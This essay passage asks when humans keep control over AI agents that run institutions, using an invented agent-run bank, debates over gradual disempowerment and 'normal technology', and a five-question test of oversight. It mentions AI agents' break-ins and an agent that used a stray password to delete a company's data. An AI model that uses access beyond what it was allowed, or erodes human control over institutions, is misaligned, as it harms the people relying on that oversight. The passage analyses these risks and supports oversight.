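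An invented example shows how the directors could lose control without losing any legal power. Ten banks each earn £50 on an average loan. One of them lets an agent set its lending policy, which saves £40 a loan and raises its earnings to £90. The others copy it, and competition over interest rates brings earnings back down to £50. A bank that returned to human policymaking would then earn £10 a loan. If it needs £20 a loan to stay in business, its directors still have the legal right to switch off the agent, but the bank would fail if they did.

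All ten banks could go back together, because borrowers would have no cheaper lender to turn to. A regulator could require this, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and foreign competitors may not have to follow it.

They also want researchers to measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Researchers could use such figures to detect a shift to agent-run lending that would not appear in court records.

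Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this kind of scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out resistance. People act on what they believe about a technology. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI might cause major social conflict long before AI systems could take over much. Lawsuits are another kind of resistance, and California's case against OpenAI is an early example.

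Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that it weakens as institutions stop needing the people who resist. So their disagreement with Jedlička is largely about timing. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still depend on the people taking part. If Jedlička is right, people will react early enough. A clear defendant could delay that reaction, because people who think someone is in charge have less reason to organise.

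### The case that nothing unusual is happening

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but reject treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and they expect controlling AI to become a larger part of people's jobs.

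On this view, the bank's five stages are a familiar kind of industrial change. Officers who used to read files now test models, set limits and investigate complaints. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still thinks the framework holds, unless there is a sharp break such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also apply the framework to the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and offer it as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

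*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier tools. It also rejects the assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

For the bank, the label matters less than whether officers in these new jobs could catch a planted error and halt the model. If they approve everything by reflex, more people could have the job of controlling AI while having less control over it.

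The two sides could also be describing different kinds of control. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand cite Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people adopt autonomous technology to gain control. A bank that automates its lending, for example, may gain control over its default rate but lose some control over wrongful refusals.

### Owners who never directed anything

People have owned companies for centuries without directing them. A shareholder in the bank has never seen a loan application, but receives dividends when lending goes well and loses money when the bank pays damages. Few people would say that humans lost control of lending when banks first sold shares, so it may seem odd to say they lose it when a bank starts using an agent.

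The comparison is a good reason not to panic about delegation itself. But shareholders gave up control to other people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish an organisation's operators, who take part directly in its decisions, from its enablers, who make those decisions possible. A company has both, while a fully autonomous machine has only enablers. At a traditional bank, shareholders are far from a lending decision, but a loan officer is close to it and can ask questions or refuse to go along. The agent-run bank has no such officer between its directors and the applicant.

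Organisations made up entirely of people can also produce results that nobody in them wants. Suppose a three-person credit committee votes separately on whether an applicant meets each of three requirements, and lends if each requirement gets a majority.

| Member | Is her income high enough? | Is her credit history good enough? | Are her debts low enough? | Would this member lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
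| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The committee lends |

The committee makes a loan that all three members would have refused. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the possibility of such results to explain how an organisation can act independently of its members. People could therefore lose control of institutions before AI existed. But Ana, Ben and Cara are in the room, so they can see that the result is absurd and change their voting rule the same afternoon. If software applied the rule to 10,000 applications, the bank might make bad loans for years before noticing the problem.

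Ownership may also be a poor way to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. People who own shares in agent-run companies could likewise stay rich for some time while having less and less say in what the companies do.

### When delegation is still control

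A traveller who asks an assistant to book a quiet hotel still controls where she sleeps, even if the assistant picks the website and the room. But starting a process is not enough to control its outcome. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself after someone presses a button. One day the robots find a part missing and redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio doesn't think the robots really decided anything, but doubts that the person who pressed the button should bear full responsibility for a result they could neither foresee nor control.

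Five questions help to tell these situations apart. They concern the party that has to answer in law:

- Could it have known? It needed enough information to see that something was wrong, while there was still time to act.
- Could it have refused? It had to be able to stop the action before it took effect, without a penalty that made refusing unrealistic.
- Could it have reversed the outcome before the harm became permanent?
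- Could it have changed the goal, and would the system have followed the new one?
- Could it have withdrawn the system at a bearable cost?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers much of the first three. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. But a bank could give its staff all of these abilities and still be unable to afford to stop the system for more than an hour.

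Knowledge matters most, so the answers to these questions shouldn't be added up into a score. A party that has every other power but lacks knowledge is only guessing when it intervenes. A party controlled a particular outcome if it could have known about it and could have refused or reversed it. It controls the general pattern of outcomes if it can see that pattern and can either change the goal or withdraw the system.

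The table applies the questions to a trading firm such as Knight Capital, the bank at the sign-off stage, and a small company such as PocketOS that deploys a coding agent.

| Could it have... | Trading firm | Lender | Agent's deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known? | Partly. Tests and alerts can reveal a faulty program, but nobody sees an order before it trades | Partly. An officer could have opened the file, but might not have spotted someone else's phone bill in it | Partly. It could have found the stray password, but not predicted that the agent would use it |
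| Refused? | Only in advance, through limits that block orders automatically | Yes, if managers really let officers override the model | Only in advance, by restricting access, because the deletion took seconds |
| Reversed the outcome? | Rarely. The other side may already have sold what it bought | Usually. The bank can still lend to her, though the loan may come too late | Only if it had kept separate backups |
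| Changed the goal? | Yes for its own program, but not for the rival programs that help to move prices | Yes. Managers can aim for fewer wrongful refusals, if they find a way to count them | Partly. It chose the task, but the developer trained the model that carried it out |
| Withdrawn the system at a bearable cost? | Yes for one program. Giving up automation altogether could ruin the firm | Yes, while it still employs people who can assess loans | Probably. Its programmers could do the work themselves, more slowly |

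The trading firm and the deployer have to exercise most of their control before the system acts. The lender has the best chance of correcting a particular mistake afterwards, because a refusal does less permanent damage than a deletion and the applicant can complain. But the lender is unlikely to correct the mistake unless someone opens her file.

Once an agent runs the bank, most of the answers get worse, although the defendant is the same. The directors see monthly profits but not individual loan refusals, so they rarely learn of a mistake in time to stop it. They can reverse a decision after a complaint if someone still has the authority to overrule the agent. They can give the agent a new goal, but may struggle to tell whether the agent is pursuing it. And if the bank has dismissed its underwriters, withdrawing the agent could mean it has to stop lending.

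A regulator could test that last answer by requiring the bank to switch the agent off in one region for a week each year and have people set policy and assess loans there. If lending in that region stopped, or lost more money than the bank could afford, the directors could not honestly tell a court that they were free to withdraw the agent at any time.
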